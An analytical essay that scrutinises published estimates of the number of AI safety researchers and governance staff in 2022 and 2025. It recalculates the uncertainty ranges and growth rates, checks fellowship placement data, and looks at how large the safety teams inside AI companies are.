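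The lower and upper bounds for the total are the sums of the lower and upper bounds in the rows. If the errors in the rows are unrelated, the resulting range is far too wide.

With a 95% interval, there is a 1 in 40 chance that the true number is below the lower bound. The chance that this happens at two given organisations is 1 in 1,600, if the errors are independent. For the total to be as low as 99, the true number at nearly every organisation would have to be about as low as its lower bound. It is much more likely that some estimates are too high and others too low, so that part of the error cancels out.

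The usual way to combine unrelated errors is to square each one, add up the squares and take the square root. The "Other" row could be too high by 65 people (80 minus 15), CHAI by 20, and DeepMind and OpenAI by 15 each. Including the smaller rows:

- Downwards: √(65² + 20² + 15² + 15² + …) = √5,416 ≈ 74
- Upwards: √(70² + 40² + 30² + 25² + 25² + …) = √9,485 ≈ 97

That gives a range of about 203 to 374 technical researchers instead of 99 to 558. The same calculation for the non-technical table gives about 70 to 128. The rule is only approximate here because many of the intervals are lopsided. The "Other" row accounts for 78% of the downward sum of squares, so better information about those 80 people would have narrowed the range more than perfect information about all 21 named organisations.

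As with Hilton's three inputs, though, the errors must be at least partly related, because one person made all the guesses using the same idea of who counts as a researcher. The right range is therefore between the narrow one and the wide one.

McAleese warned that the true figures could be higher because neither range accounts for organisations missing from the list. Hilton adapted the table, keeping almost the same wide bounds but treating them as a 90% interval.

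### The row of 80 and other corrections

The largest row in the 2022 table began as a count of people who had posted on the Alignment Forum. Two days after McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Thomas Kwa objected in a comment that most of these people weren't independent, so the table counted them twice. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Victoria Krakovna, for example, wrote some of that year's top posts, but they worked at the Alignment Research Center, MIRI and DeepMind, which each had their own row. Kwa thought four or five of the top authors were double-counted.

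On 2 October McAleese replaced the row with a count of everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and didn't work at another listed organisation, about 80 people. They included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, people in training programmes such as SERI MATS (later MATS), which pairs new researchers with mentors, and students such as Marius Hobbhahn, who was then doing a PhD.

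Oddly, removing the double-counting seems to have increased the Alignment Forum row. A separate table in the same post, which McAleese used to model growth, totals 237 and still has what look like the older figures (50 for the Alignment Forum, 30 for CHAI and 15 for MIRI). Raising the forum row by 30, lowering CHAI and MIRI by 5 each, and adding the four groups missing from that table (20 people) gives exactly 277.

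It is doubtful that all 80 worked full-time on safety. In McAleese's model of posting frequency, about 80 authors posted once in six months, 16 posted twice and 6 posted three times. Someone who posts once in six months could be a full-time researcher or a student who works on safety as a hobby. But the row also leaves out any independent researcher who never posted there. Bounds of 15 and 150 seem reasonable.

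Another reader thought that CHAI had perhaps 6 people doing alignment research, when McAleese's estimate was 30. McAleese checked its website, found 2 researchers, 6 research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns, 40 in total, and settled on 25. Most of the gap between 6 and 40 comes from disagreement about whether to include students and interns, which more careful counting wouldn't settle. McAleese also deleted the rows for Google Brain and Meta because there was so little information about them.

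The non-technical total fell only from 93 to 86, despite many changes to individual rows. When it stood at 93, a commenter called Mauricio argued that about 55 was more accurate. McAleese then removed two organisations with no full-time researchers, lowered the figures for four others and moved GoodAI to the technical table, which together reduced the total by 40. McAleese also raised the figures for OpenAI and DeepMind and included three new rows, which added 33.

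### How McAleese built the 2025 list

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data on organisations. In reply to a reader's question, McAleese said that the staff estimates came from visiting the organisations' websites, and that Gemini was used only to find the organisations.

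McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and described each 2025 number as "an intuitive guess based on this information". The 2022 numbers could fairly be described the same way, but they came with bounds and a confidence rating. The 2025 numbers have neither, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate of 50 for the UK AI Security Institute is firmer than the estimate of 30 for Google DeepMind.

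The 2025 table has no "Other" row, so it leaves out nearly all independent researchers and students outside the listed groups, who made up 29% of the 2022 technical total. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk, whereas the 2025 table covers misuse and security as well as misalignment, and includes small companies that protect AI products from attack. The broader scope adds few people. Four such companies, Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI, have 15 staff between them in the table.

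### Two versions and a duplicated row

McAleese posted the 2025 count on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, and the two versions now give different numbers.

| | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Active technical organisations | 68 | 67 |
| Technical FTE | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 45 | 49 |
| Non-technical FTE | 489 | 500 |
| Total FTE | 1,109 | 1,104 |

The technical figures differ because of Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and had two rows in the original table, one with 10 FTE and one with 40. A reader asked whether these were the core team and the hackathon volunteers. McAleese said it was a mistake, and the LessWrong table now has a single row of 30. That is more than seven times the 4 people listed in 2022, and McAleese didn't explain the new figure.

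Merging the rows should have lowered the total by 20, but the published total fell by only 16, from 620 to 604. The rows in the EA Forum table add up to 624 active FTE, so the original total was 4 too low. The LessWrong rows add up to 629, and subtracting 25 for three groups marked as closed gives the published 604, although the bottom line of that table still shows the old 645. The LessWrong non-technical total includes four more organisations with 11 staff, but they don't appear in the table below it.

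The headline total rounds to 1,100 in both versions, but 604 and 500 are the better figures to use because they include the corrections.

### Where the technical staff work

McAleese sorted the technical organisations by research topic. The following split groups the organisations in both tables by type of employer instead. Some cases are debatable. The university row for 2025 includes a Harvard student team and the Prague group, and would be 126 without them.

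| Type of employer | 2022 | 2025 | Largest rows in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 55 | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 |
| Universities | 68 | 136 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 51 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| Non-profit research groups | 44 | 171 | METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| Training programmes and shared workspaces | 4 | 83 | Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
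| Start-ups and other small companies | 26 | 73 | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| "Other" | 80 | – | – |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** | |

Non-profits grew the most. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, both date from 2023 in McAleese's table and together have 50 people. Almost all the government staff work at one institute, also from 2023, which is the largest employer on the technical list.

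The increase in training programmes is partly due to a change in categories. People in SERI MATS were counted under "Other" in 2022, but MATS has its own row in 2025. It isn't clear whether its 20 FTE are staff, trainees or a mixture.

The large companies' share fell from 20% to 15%, which is hard to believe given how fast these companies were growing. McAleese's estimate for OpenAI even fell, from 20 safety researchers in 2022 to 15 in 2025. Readers also questioned the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the fall in share may come from undercounting.

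### More organisations of the same size

The 2022 table has 21 named organisations with an average of 9.4 people each, and the 2025 table has 66 active ones with an average of 9.2. (McAleese gives 67, but the LessWrong table has one row fewer.) So the technical total rose because the list got longer.

| Technical organisations | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In both tables and still active | 167 | 223 |
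| In both tables, marked as closed by 2025 | 28 | 0 |
| Only in the 2022 table (Encultured AI) | 2 | – |
| Only in the 2025 table, founded by 2022 | – | 143 |
| Only in the 2025 table, founded later | – | 238 |
| "Other" | 80 | – |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** |

The 17 organisations in both tables that were still active grew by 56 people, or about a third, in three years. Apart Research and Anthropic added 51 of them. Gains and losses at the other 15 roughly cancelled out, and some of the losses probably reflect a change in McAleese's judgement. For example, CHAI's count fell from 25 to 10, though someone who works there said the real figure was about 18.

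The 238 people at newer organisations are the clearest sign of real growth, although some of them must have moved from older groups or been counted previously in the "Other" row. The 143 at older organisations are harder to interpret because McAleese left those organisations out of the 2022 technical table, even though they already existed. Some of the 143 were therefore already doing this work in 2022.

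### People outside AI safety organisations

The main objection to the 2025 count came from the same CHAI researcher, who argued in an EA Forum comment that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many people do safety research outside self-described safety organisations, and the researcher could vouch for this in academic technical research. Some employees of safety organisations also work on other things, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the people left out to outnumber them.

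McAleese agreed completely, and said that the count used staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. McAleese said it leaves out, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The CHAI researcher replied that this was only part of the problem, because some people work on safety more or less full-time without using the label.

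The researcher also pointed out that Chinese groups were missing from the technical list, including a Beijing institute with "AI safety" in its name, and that some American universities have "responsible AI" programmes that might qualify. A list of self-described safety organisations ought to have included the Beijing institute. Whether the "responsible AI" programmes belong depends on the definition of AI safety, and the researcher asked McAleese to publish the rules for deciding what counted.

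The objection is right about what the number measures, but it doesn't establish how many people the count misses. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives some idea, because it groups work by research agenda instead of by employer and roughly estimates the staff on some agendas. It estimates that "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs, has more than 500 FTE "in some sense", mostly in the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. That one agenda is nearly as large as McAleese's whole technical total.

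Most of those people probably shouldn't be added to the 604. The same teams also make models more helpful and commercially useful, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. But if safety work includes all training that makes a model behave as intended, the technical total could nearly double, even with the same list of organisations.

### Is the 2025 total 50% to 100% too low?

A LessWrong reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. McAleese's 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 graph showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the true 2025 figure would be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff instead of 604.

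The inference is clever, but the revision for 2016 has a different cause. McAleese didn't count anyone in 2016. Both graphs fill in past years from each organisation's current size and founding date, and McAleese changed the rule for doing this. In 2022 each organisation grew in a straight line from its founding. In 2025 each one had its current size from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. Applying both rules to both tables separates the effect of the rule from the effect of finding more people:

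| Estimate for 2016 | 2022 table | 2025 table |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth from 1 person | 31 | 33 |
| Current size from the start | 110 | 108 |

Under the same rule, the two tables give almost the same figure for 2016. The new rule accounts for almost all of the apparent increase of more than 50 researchers. McAleese's reply to the reader mentioned both the rule and the longer list of organisations, but the longer list makes almost no difference for that year.

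The 143 people at older organisations missing from the 2022 table provide a better test. If those organisations were already at their 2025 size in 2022, the first count was too low by 143 people, or 52% of the 277 it included. If they grew in a straight line from one person each, they had about 52 people in 2022, and the count was too low by 19%. Both figures may be too high, since some of these people were probably already in the "Other" row. An undercount of the same proportion in 2025 would put the true technical total between about 720 and 920. The top of that range only just reaches the bottom of the reader's range.

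The reader could still be right for other reasons. The company rows may be too low, as several readers suspected. Olson suggested in March 2026 that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but that is compatible with a higher count, since a full plane could hold two or three times the 90 people in those rows. Comparing the two tables also reveals only the omissions that McAleese later noticed, not researchers missing from both.

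## How fast the field has grown

McAleese published a growth rate for technical AI safety research with each count: 28% a year in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* and 21% a year in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Growth probably didn't slow down, because most of the difference comes from a change in how McAleese guessed each organisation's past size. Comparing the two counts directly gives growth of about 30% a year.

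Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If a field grows by a fraction g every year, the number of years it takes to double is

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 28% a year this is 0.693 ÷ 0.247, or 2.8 years. At 21% it is 3.6 years, and at 30% it is 2.6. The differences add up: a field of 1,100 people in September 2025 would reach 4,400 in spring 2031 at 28% a year, but not until the end of 2032 at 21%.

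### Guessing the size of the field in past years

McAleese counted staff only in 2022 and 2025, and estimated the earlier points on both growth curves from each organisation's founding date and its size at the time of the count. For the 2022 curve, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero staff (or from one, as McAleese later described it), and for the 2025 curve, that each had kept the same number of staff since its founding.

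Google DeepMind is a good example because it is old and fairly large. McAleese dates it to 2010 and gives it 30 technical safety staff in 2025. The straight-line rule starts from one person, so the estimated number of staff in year t is 1 + 29 × (t − 2010) ÷ 15. The fixed-size rule gives 30 in every year. The table also applies both rules to every technical organisation on the 2025 list.

| Year | Google DeepMind, straight-line | Google DeepMind, fixed-size | All technical, straight-line | All technical, fixed-size |
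|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 30 | 9 | 50 |
| 2015 | 11 | 30 | 25 | 56 |
| 2020 | 20 | 30 | 79 | 154 |
| 2022 | 24 | 30 | 157 | 386 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 604 | 604 |

Both rules end at 604, so the growth rate depends on how high the earlier years are. Going from 9 people to 604 means multiplying by 67, while going from 50 to 604 means multiplying by only 12. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year under the fixed-size rule, the same as McAleese's figure. The same fit gives 30% under the straight-line rule. So if McAleese had kept the old rule, the new post would have reported slightly faster growth than the old one. (The comparison is a little loose, because the 2022 curve starts in 2000.)

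The growth rates for organisations support the same conclusion. They can be calculated from founding dates, without past staff numbers. McAleese's estimate rose from 14% a year in 2022 to 24% in 2025. Staff growth is unlikely to have slowed while the number of organisations grew faster, unless the new organisations were tiny.

Neither rule describes real organisations very well. Farquhar estimated that DeepMind had 3 to 4 FTE at the end of 2016. The straight-line rule gives about 13 for that year and the fixed-size rule gives 30, both far too high. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI at the time. McAleese agreed that the graph's figure of about 50 was too high, and blamed the fixed-size rule. The straight-line rule gives 25 for 2015, which fits the reader's estimate much better.

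The straight-line rule undercounts staff in recent years. It gives the UK AI Security Institute one technical employee in 2023, about 25 in 2024 and 50 in 2025, though a government body with a budget can hire dozens of people in its first year. McAleese also noted that the rule fails for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. His actual count in 2022 was 277, well above the straight-line figure of 157 and well below the fixed-size figure of 386.

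Because the fixed-size rule keeps each organisation's headcount constant, the total changes only when an organisation opens or closes. The estimate counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff from 2021, although McAleese counted 15 there in 2022, so hiring the other 25 adds nothing to the curve. The 21% therefore measures how fast people founded organisations, weighted by how big those organisations are now.

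The 21% figure can't show whether AI safety is growing more slowly than the rest of AI, because a different assumption about the past raises it to 30%. One reader compared the 21% with a rough estimate that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30% to 40% a year, concluded that safety was growing a bit more slowly, and may well be right.

### The same organisations in 2022 and 2025

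Technical staff rose from 277 to 604 in three years, a factor of 2.18. This direct comparison, which needs no back-projection, gives compound growth of 30% a year. McAleese's original total of 620, before the correction for Apart Research, gives 31%. The rounded figures of 300 and 600 give only 26%, because rounding 277 up to 300 understates the growth.

But the two lists cover different organisations, so only part of the rise is growth in the field. The table groups staff by whether McAleese listed their organisation in 2022.

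| Where the staff were | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Governance, 2022 | Governance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| Older organisations that McAleese left out in 2022 | – | 143 | – | 128 |
| Organisations new since 2023 | – | 238 | – | 195 |
| "Other" | 80 | – | 10 | – |
| In the published total but not in the table | – | – | – | 11 |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** | **86** | **500** |

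The technical headcount rose by 327. New organisations account for 238 of these people, and the organisations McAleese had already named gained 26 overall. The other 63 come from changes to the list, because McAleese added 143 people at older organisations and dropped the 80 people in the "Other" row.

Under the straight-line rule, 91 of those 143 people joined after 2022, but under the fixed-size rule none did. So the organisations on the two lists gained between 264 and 355 people, and their staff grew by 21% to 34% a year.

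Staff growth can overstate growth in the field, because an independent researcher who takes a job was already in it. At the extreme, if everyone in the "Other" row had moved to a listed organisation by 2025, the number of new people would fall to between 184 and 275, and the growth rate to between 13% and 22%. These figures are too low, because new independent researchers and students have surely arrived since 2022 and the 2025 table leaves out nearly all of them. Growth of 20% to 30% a year seems most reasonable. More than half of the published rise is real, and perhaps all of it, because the two changes to the list partly offset each other.

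The organisations McAleese named in 2022 contributed little to this growth. Their technical staff rose from 197 to 223, or 4% a year. The rate is 10% a year if we exclude organisations that had closed or dropped off the list by 2025, but this overstates the growth because it ignores the jobs that disappeared.

In governance, by contrast, the 12 organisations in both tables grew from 76 people to 166, or 30% a year. Three of them account for 67 of the 90 additional people: the Centre for the Governance of AI grew from 10 to 40, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 4 to 25, and Epoch AI from 4 to 20.

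The Leverhulme figure may have risen without any hiring. In 2022 McAleese found 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows there, noted that many of them worked at other organisations, and settled on 4 after a reader objected to higher numbers. Counting all 21 fellows would have given a number close to the 2025 figure. The same may be true of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, whose figure went from 10 to 20. In 2022 McAleese found a core of about 5 researchers there and another 20 to 30 people around them, so either figure could describe the same staff. The other ten organisations grew from 62 people to 121, or 25% a year.

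The published governance totals imply much faster growth, from 86 to 500, or 80% a year. That rate is so high mostly because the 2022 list was short. If all 128 people at older organisations already worked there in 2022, growth on a consistent list was 34% a year. If those organisations added the same number of people each year, they had about 61 people in 2022 and the rate was 53%. Governance probably grew faster than technical research, but at a rate well below 80% a year.

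McAleese also reports that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or nearly 90% a year. Researchers choose their own tags, so the increase includes both new researchers and existing ones who adopted a newly popular label.

### A straight line that grows by 30% a year

McAleese reports that a linear model fits the governance data well from 2010 to 2025 and describes growth of about 30% a year. But a linear model adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises and can't stay at about 30%.

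A straight line fitted to the governance totals under the fixed-size rule rises by about 33 people a year. That is 30% growth for a field of 110 people, roughly its size in 2017 under this rule, but 7% for a field of 489. Governance organisations would have had to add about 115 people in the year to September 2025 to grow by 30% and reach 500.

The 30% is probably the average annual growth rate between the first and last points on the graph. DeepMind's governance team, listed with 10 people, is the only one in the table that dates back to 2010, and growing from 10 people to 500 in 15 years takes 30% a year. Growing from 1 organisation to 49 also takes 30% a year. But DeepMind did not start with 10 people working on governance. If it had started with one, the rate would be 51% a year, so the 30% depends heavily on an incorrect starting figure.

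### Did growth slow down in 2025?

McAleese's curves for technical organisations and staff flatten at the end, and one reader thought they looked more like S-curves than exponentials, which would mean the field was approaching a maximum size. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't include organisations founded later that year.

That explains some of the fall. The table lists 136 technical staff at organisations founded in 2023, 83 at those founded in 2024, and 24 at those founded in 2025. The 2025 figure covers only nine months, but scaling it up to twelve gives only 32, which is still a steep fall.

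The fixed-size rule probably explains most of the rest, since it would make almost any young, growing field look as if it had just slowed down. An organisation founded in 2023 had two years to hire before McAleese looked at its team page, while one founded in 2025 had a few months. Very new groups are also harder to find. As the 2025 organisations grow, a later count using the same rule will raise their 2025 figures and straighten the curve.

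People who hire in the field describe no slowdown. Kidd said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that FAR.AI (a nonprofit research group) and MATS were each doubling. These are spoken figures for three successful teams, so they don't give a growth rate for the whole field. But they show how much growth a rule can miss if it assumes every team's size stays fixed.

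### How the 2022 forecasts did

In 2022 McAleese extended the curve both backward and forward, projecting 484 technical researchers for 2025. The actual count was 604, and McAleese describes the error as about 20%.

Comparing the forecast with the 2025 total isn't a fair test, because the forecast's starting list and the 2025 list don't count the same kinds of people. The starting list left out the older organisations where McAleese later found 143 people. Without them, the 2025 total is 461, which makes the forecast 5% too high. But the starting list also included 50 people from the Alignment Forum, a category missing from the 2025 list. Adding 50 to the 461 gives 511, which makes the forecast 5% too low. On either basis, the forecast was more accurate than McAleese judged, though some of that accuracy was luck, since the rule for past years was a guess.

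The forecast for organisations was much less accurate. McAleese expected the number of technical organisations to grow from 20 in 2022 to 40 by 2029, which implies about 30 in 2025. Excluding older organisations that the first list missed, there were 46 in 2025, of which 17 were still active from that list and 29 were new. The model predicted the number of people roughly correctly but far too few organisations, because the new ones were smaller than it implied. Better searching may explain part of the gap, since McAleese used an AI research tool to look for organisations in 2025.

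The 2022 post gives two forecasts for the number of technical researchers. The body has it growing from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, and the conclusion from about 300 to 1,000 by 2030. The first requires growth of 31% a year and the second 16%, compared with the model's 28%. From 604 in September 2025, the field would pass 1,000 in summer 2027 at 30% a year or in spring 2028 at 21%, so even the earlier forecast date of 2028 looks reachable.

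McAleese's updated 2024 estimate of about 580 people, posted in a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, looks a little low. Steady exponential growth between the totals of 400 and 1,100 would give about 660 people in spring 2024, although the broader scope of the 2025 count could explain all of the difference.

### More fellows than new jobs

Training programmes offer another check on growth, because graduates who stay in the field should appear in the headcount. A spring 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 now work on AI safety or security. If that held for every programme, 1,600 to 2,000 fellows a year would go on to work in the field, whereas a field of 1,100 people growing by 25% a year would add only 275.

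The 80% figure comes from surveys that alumni chose whether to answer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four programmes responded, or 46% of the total, and that 78% of them were working or interning on alignment or doing independent alignment research. That is 56 of about 157 alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

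Newer data don't narrow this down much. MATS (2026) analysed a late-2025 survey with 123 respondents. Its table shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but its summary gives 50% to "80%+" for a similar category. In one cohort, 94% of respondents are at a safety organisation and 100% are at a frontier AI company, so either the categories overlap or the coding is wrong. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on what the programme achieves. It still gave a figure of 80% for pre-2025 alumni when advertising its autumn 2026 programme.

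Even if 80% is right for MATS, it includes people whom McAleese's 2025 count would miss, such as interns and independent researchers. MATS is also one of the most prestigious programmes, which probably helps its alumni find jobs. Some other programmes are shorter or remote, and their alumni may be less committed.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the only attempt to look across programmes. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and also found about 80% in AI safety. Two commenters were surprised that the share was so high. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged many cases by eye. The sample included only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which people with a job in the field have more reason to do.

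Clay's data are more useful on repeat fellows. Of the 647 people, 80 had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 did one afterwards. If 12% of the people finishing in 2026 had already done a fellowship, the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates would include about 1,750 to 2,200 newcomers. The true share of repeats is probably higher, because people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. It also varies by programme. About 7% of MATS fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 20% of fellows at ERA, a research fellowship that seems to feed into others. Pivotal, another research fellowship, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone, and anyone who finished both in 2026 would be counted twice in that year's total.

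Other fellows still have degrees to finish. Kidd said that 20% of MATS fellows had no bachelor's degree, and some Pivotal alumni have started PhDs. A doctoral student may do excellent safety research, but McAleese's table would include them only if it had a row for their research group.

Many fellows also want a job and don't get one. Kidd said organisations have money and openings but struggle to find people good enough to justify the time it takes to manage them. Some managers at AI companies already have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, so they look for recruits who can soon lead projects themselves. People with moderate retraining often don't meet that standard.

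The field grows by fewer people than it hires, because some people leave. Nobody seems to publish how many leave each year. If it were 10%, a field of 1,100 would have to hire 110 people a year to stay the same size. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. It can be hard to say whether such people have left the field. Of three alumni who told MATS they were working on AI capabilities, one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

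A rough calculation starts with 2,250 people finishing a fellowship, or 1,980 after removing 12% as repeats. To grow by 275 people and replace 110 leavers, the field has to hire 385 people, which is 19% of the 1,980. Growth of 25% a year is therefore consistent with the fellowship numbers if about one in five new fellows gets a job that McAleese would count. The share would be lower if some of the 385 never did a fellowship.

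One in five could be right as an average across some 20 programmes, but the best placement figure from 2026 is well above it. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Many more found safety jobs elsewhere. If 35% of all new fellows found full-time safety jobs, the field would gain about 580 people after departures and grow by more than 50% in a year. The average across programmes is presumably lower, because Anthropic can choose from a very strong pool and has more money to hire than most nonprofits.

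Kidd's own figures fit slower growth. According to *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), applications from would-be MATS fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and those from mentors by 2.2, but "deployed research talent" by only 1.25. Kidd doesn't say how he calculated the last figure, or whether it covers the whole field or only MATS alumni. If it is right, interest in AI safety careers is growing much faster than the number of people in them.

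Some of the gap is only a delay. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. Even so, many fellows who finish in the second half of 2026 won't have a job until 2027, and none of the 2026 fellows could have affected a count from September 2025.

The last explanation is that McAleese's count was too low. At about the time of the 2025 count, MATS said that more than 200 of its alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". McAleese's table omits RAND, an American research institute, and lists a total of 195 technical staff at the other seven. Many of the alumni may work at employers MATS didn't name, but it would be surprising if one training programme had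 supplied nearly everyone at these seven. Anthropic's fellowship raises the same doubt. If nearly all of its 200 fellows have finished, 35% is about 70 people, while McAleese estimated that Anthropic had only 40 technical safety staff in 2025.

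## Safety staff inside the AI companies

The companies that train the most capable AI models employ some of the largest groups of safety researchers, but outsiders know less about these groups than about most others. AI companies rarely publish the names of everyone on their safety teams, whereas nonprofits and university labs usually list all their staff online. When McAleese rated the evidence for each organisation in 2022, Anthropic was the only one on the technical list rated "low".

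Even a full list of safety teams would leave people out, because much safety work happens in teams whose main job is something else. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team develops safety methods, then works with the engineers who build Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, to get those methods into the product. A Gemini engineer might spend a month on this safety work, but their job title wouldn't show it. In 2024 a member of the AGI team wrote that there was no sharp line between its work and that of Gemini Safety, a separate group that trains and tests current models.

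Job titles don't help much in deciding whom to count, either. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's word for checking whether its models could cause severe harm, and "safeguards" can mean anything from research to blocking users. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online guide to safety research, lists interpretability researchers alongside a mitigations group whose work includes banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. Both groups make AI safer in some sense, but only the interpretability researchers would obviously belong in a count of safety researchers.

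Different writers can also label the same person differently. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described Sharma as a senior safety researcher, while Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) called Sharma head of the Safeguards Research team. Someone who excluded safeguards staff from a headcount might include Sharma based on the first description but not the second.

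The blog post also describes OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which had seven employees when the company disbanded it that month. A search for the word "alignment" would have found all seven, but the team's job was to make sure OpenAI's work benefited humanity, which isn't the same as technical alignment research.

### Two counts made six months apart

McAleese's table for September 2025 lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90. In a March 2026 column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary. For the three companies on both lists, the total went from 85 to about 370.

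McAleese's company figures cover only full-time technical teams, with policy staff in a separate table. Mentat describes Olson's method as undisclosed and the column's figures as paywalled, so its summary is weak evidence about how Olson reached the total.

Before turning to staffing, Olson's column lists problems with current AI products, including their errors and their effects on mental health. This suggests that Olson meant safety to include those problems and may have counted the people who work on them, most of whom McAleese would leave out.

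Mentat gives figures of roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but none for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If both figures are part of Olson's total, about 170 people are left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That assumption is quite uncertain, because Mentat says only that the OpenAI and xAI figures have "been reported", and they could come from someone else's count.

According to Mentat, the four companies had more than 11,000 employees, which makes the safety share 3.4%. This percentage is harder to interpret than the headcount because it also depends on how many salespeople and product managers a company has. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff and that number didn't change, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. It would have to hire another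 156 to keep the share the same.

The blog post's title also shows how people can repeat a count of company staff as if it covered the whole field. "Every AI safety researcher" includes those at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which employ most of the people on McAleese's technical list, but the count covers only four companies.

### What current and former staff have said

A few people with inside knowledge have given figures. The best source for OpenAI is Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate, given to Fortune that August, that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. The DeepMind figures come from the AGI safety team's posts and replies to readers, including a comparison with Anthropic by Rohin Shah, who leads the team.

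| Company | Date | Who gave the figure | Size | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before the 2024 departures | Kokotajlo | About 30 | People working on AGI safety |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Kokotajlo | About 16 | People working on AGI safety |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | A member of the safety team | 30 to 50 | AGI alignment and frontier safety, without current-model safety or robustness |
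| Anthropic | February 2025 | Shah | Probably "substantially larger" than DeepMind's team | Safety team, not defined further |

The DeepMind range is unusual because it reflects uncertainty about whom to count rather than about who worked there. The team member presumably knew everyone, but still thought any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The broadest definition therefore gives a count two thirds higher than the narrowest.

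The team also said that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, using one "specific but arbitrary" boundary. At those rates, a team of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would have had 22 to 36 at the end of 2023 and 16 to 26 at the end of 2022. McAleese's 2022 estimate of 20 is within that last range.

The 2025 estimate of 30 fits less well. It is at the bottom of the range for a year earlier, and the team was recruiting researchers and engineers in early 2025. If the team grew by another 37% after August 2024, it would have had between 41 and 69 people by August 2025. One LessWrong reader who saw McAleese's table thought the team had more than 40.

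McAleese's use of publications probably explains part of the shortfall. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the team's work on mitigations is unpublished, and so is its recent experimental work on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers.

Publications can also make a team look bigger than it is. Shah said in February 2025 that about 10 members of the DeepMind team did substantial mentoring of outside researchers, and that over the previous year they had supervised about 50 people, who produced about 25 papers. Counting everyone named on those papers as DeepMind staff could double the estimate of the team's size.

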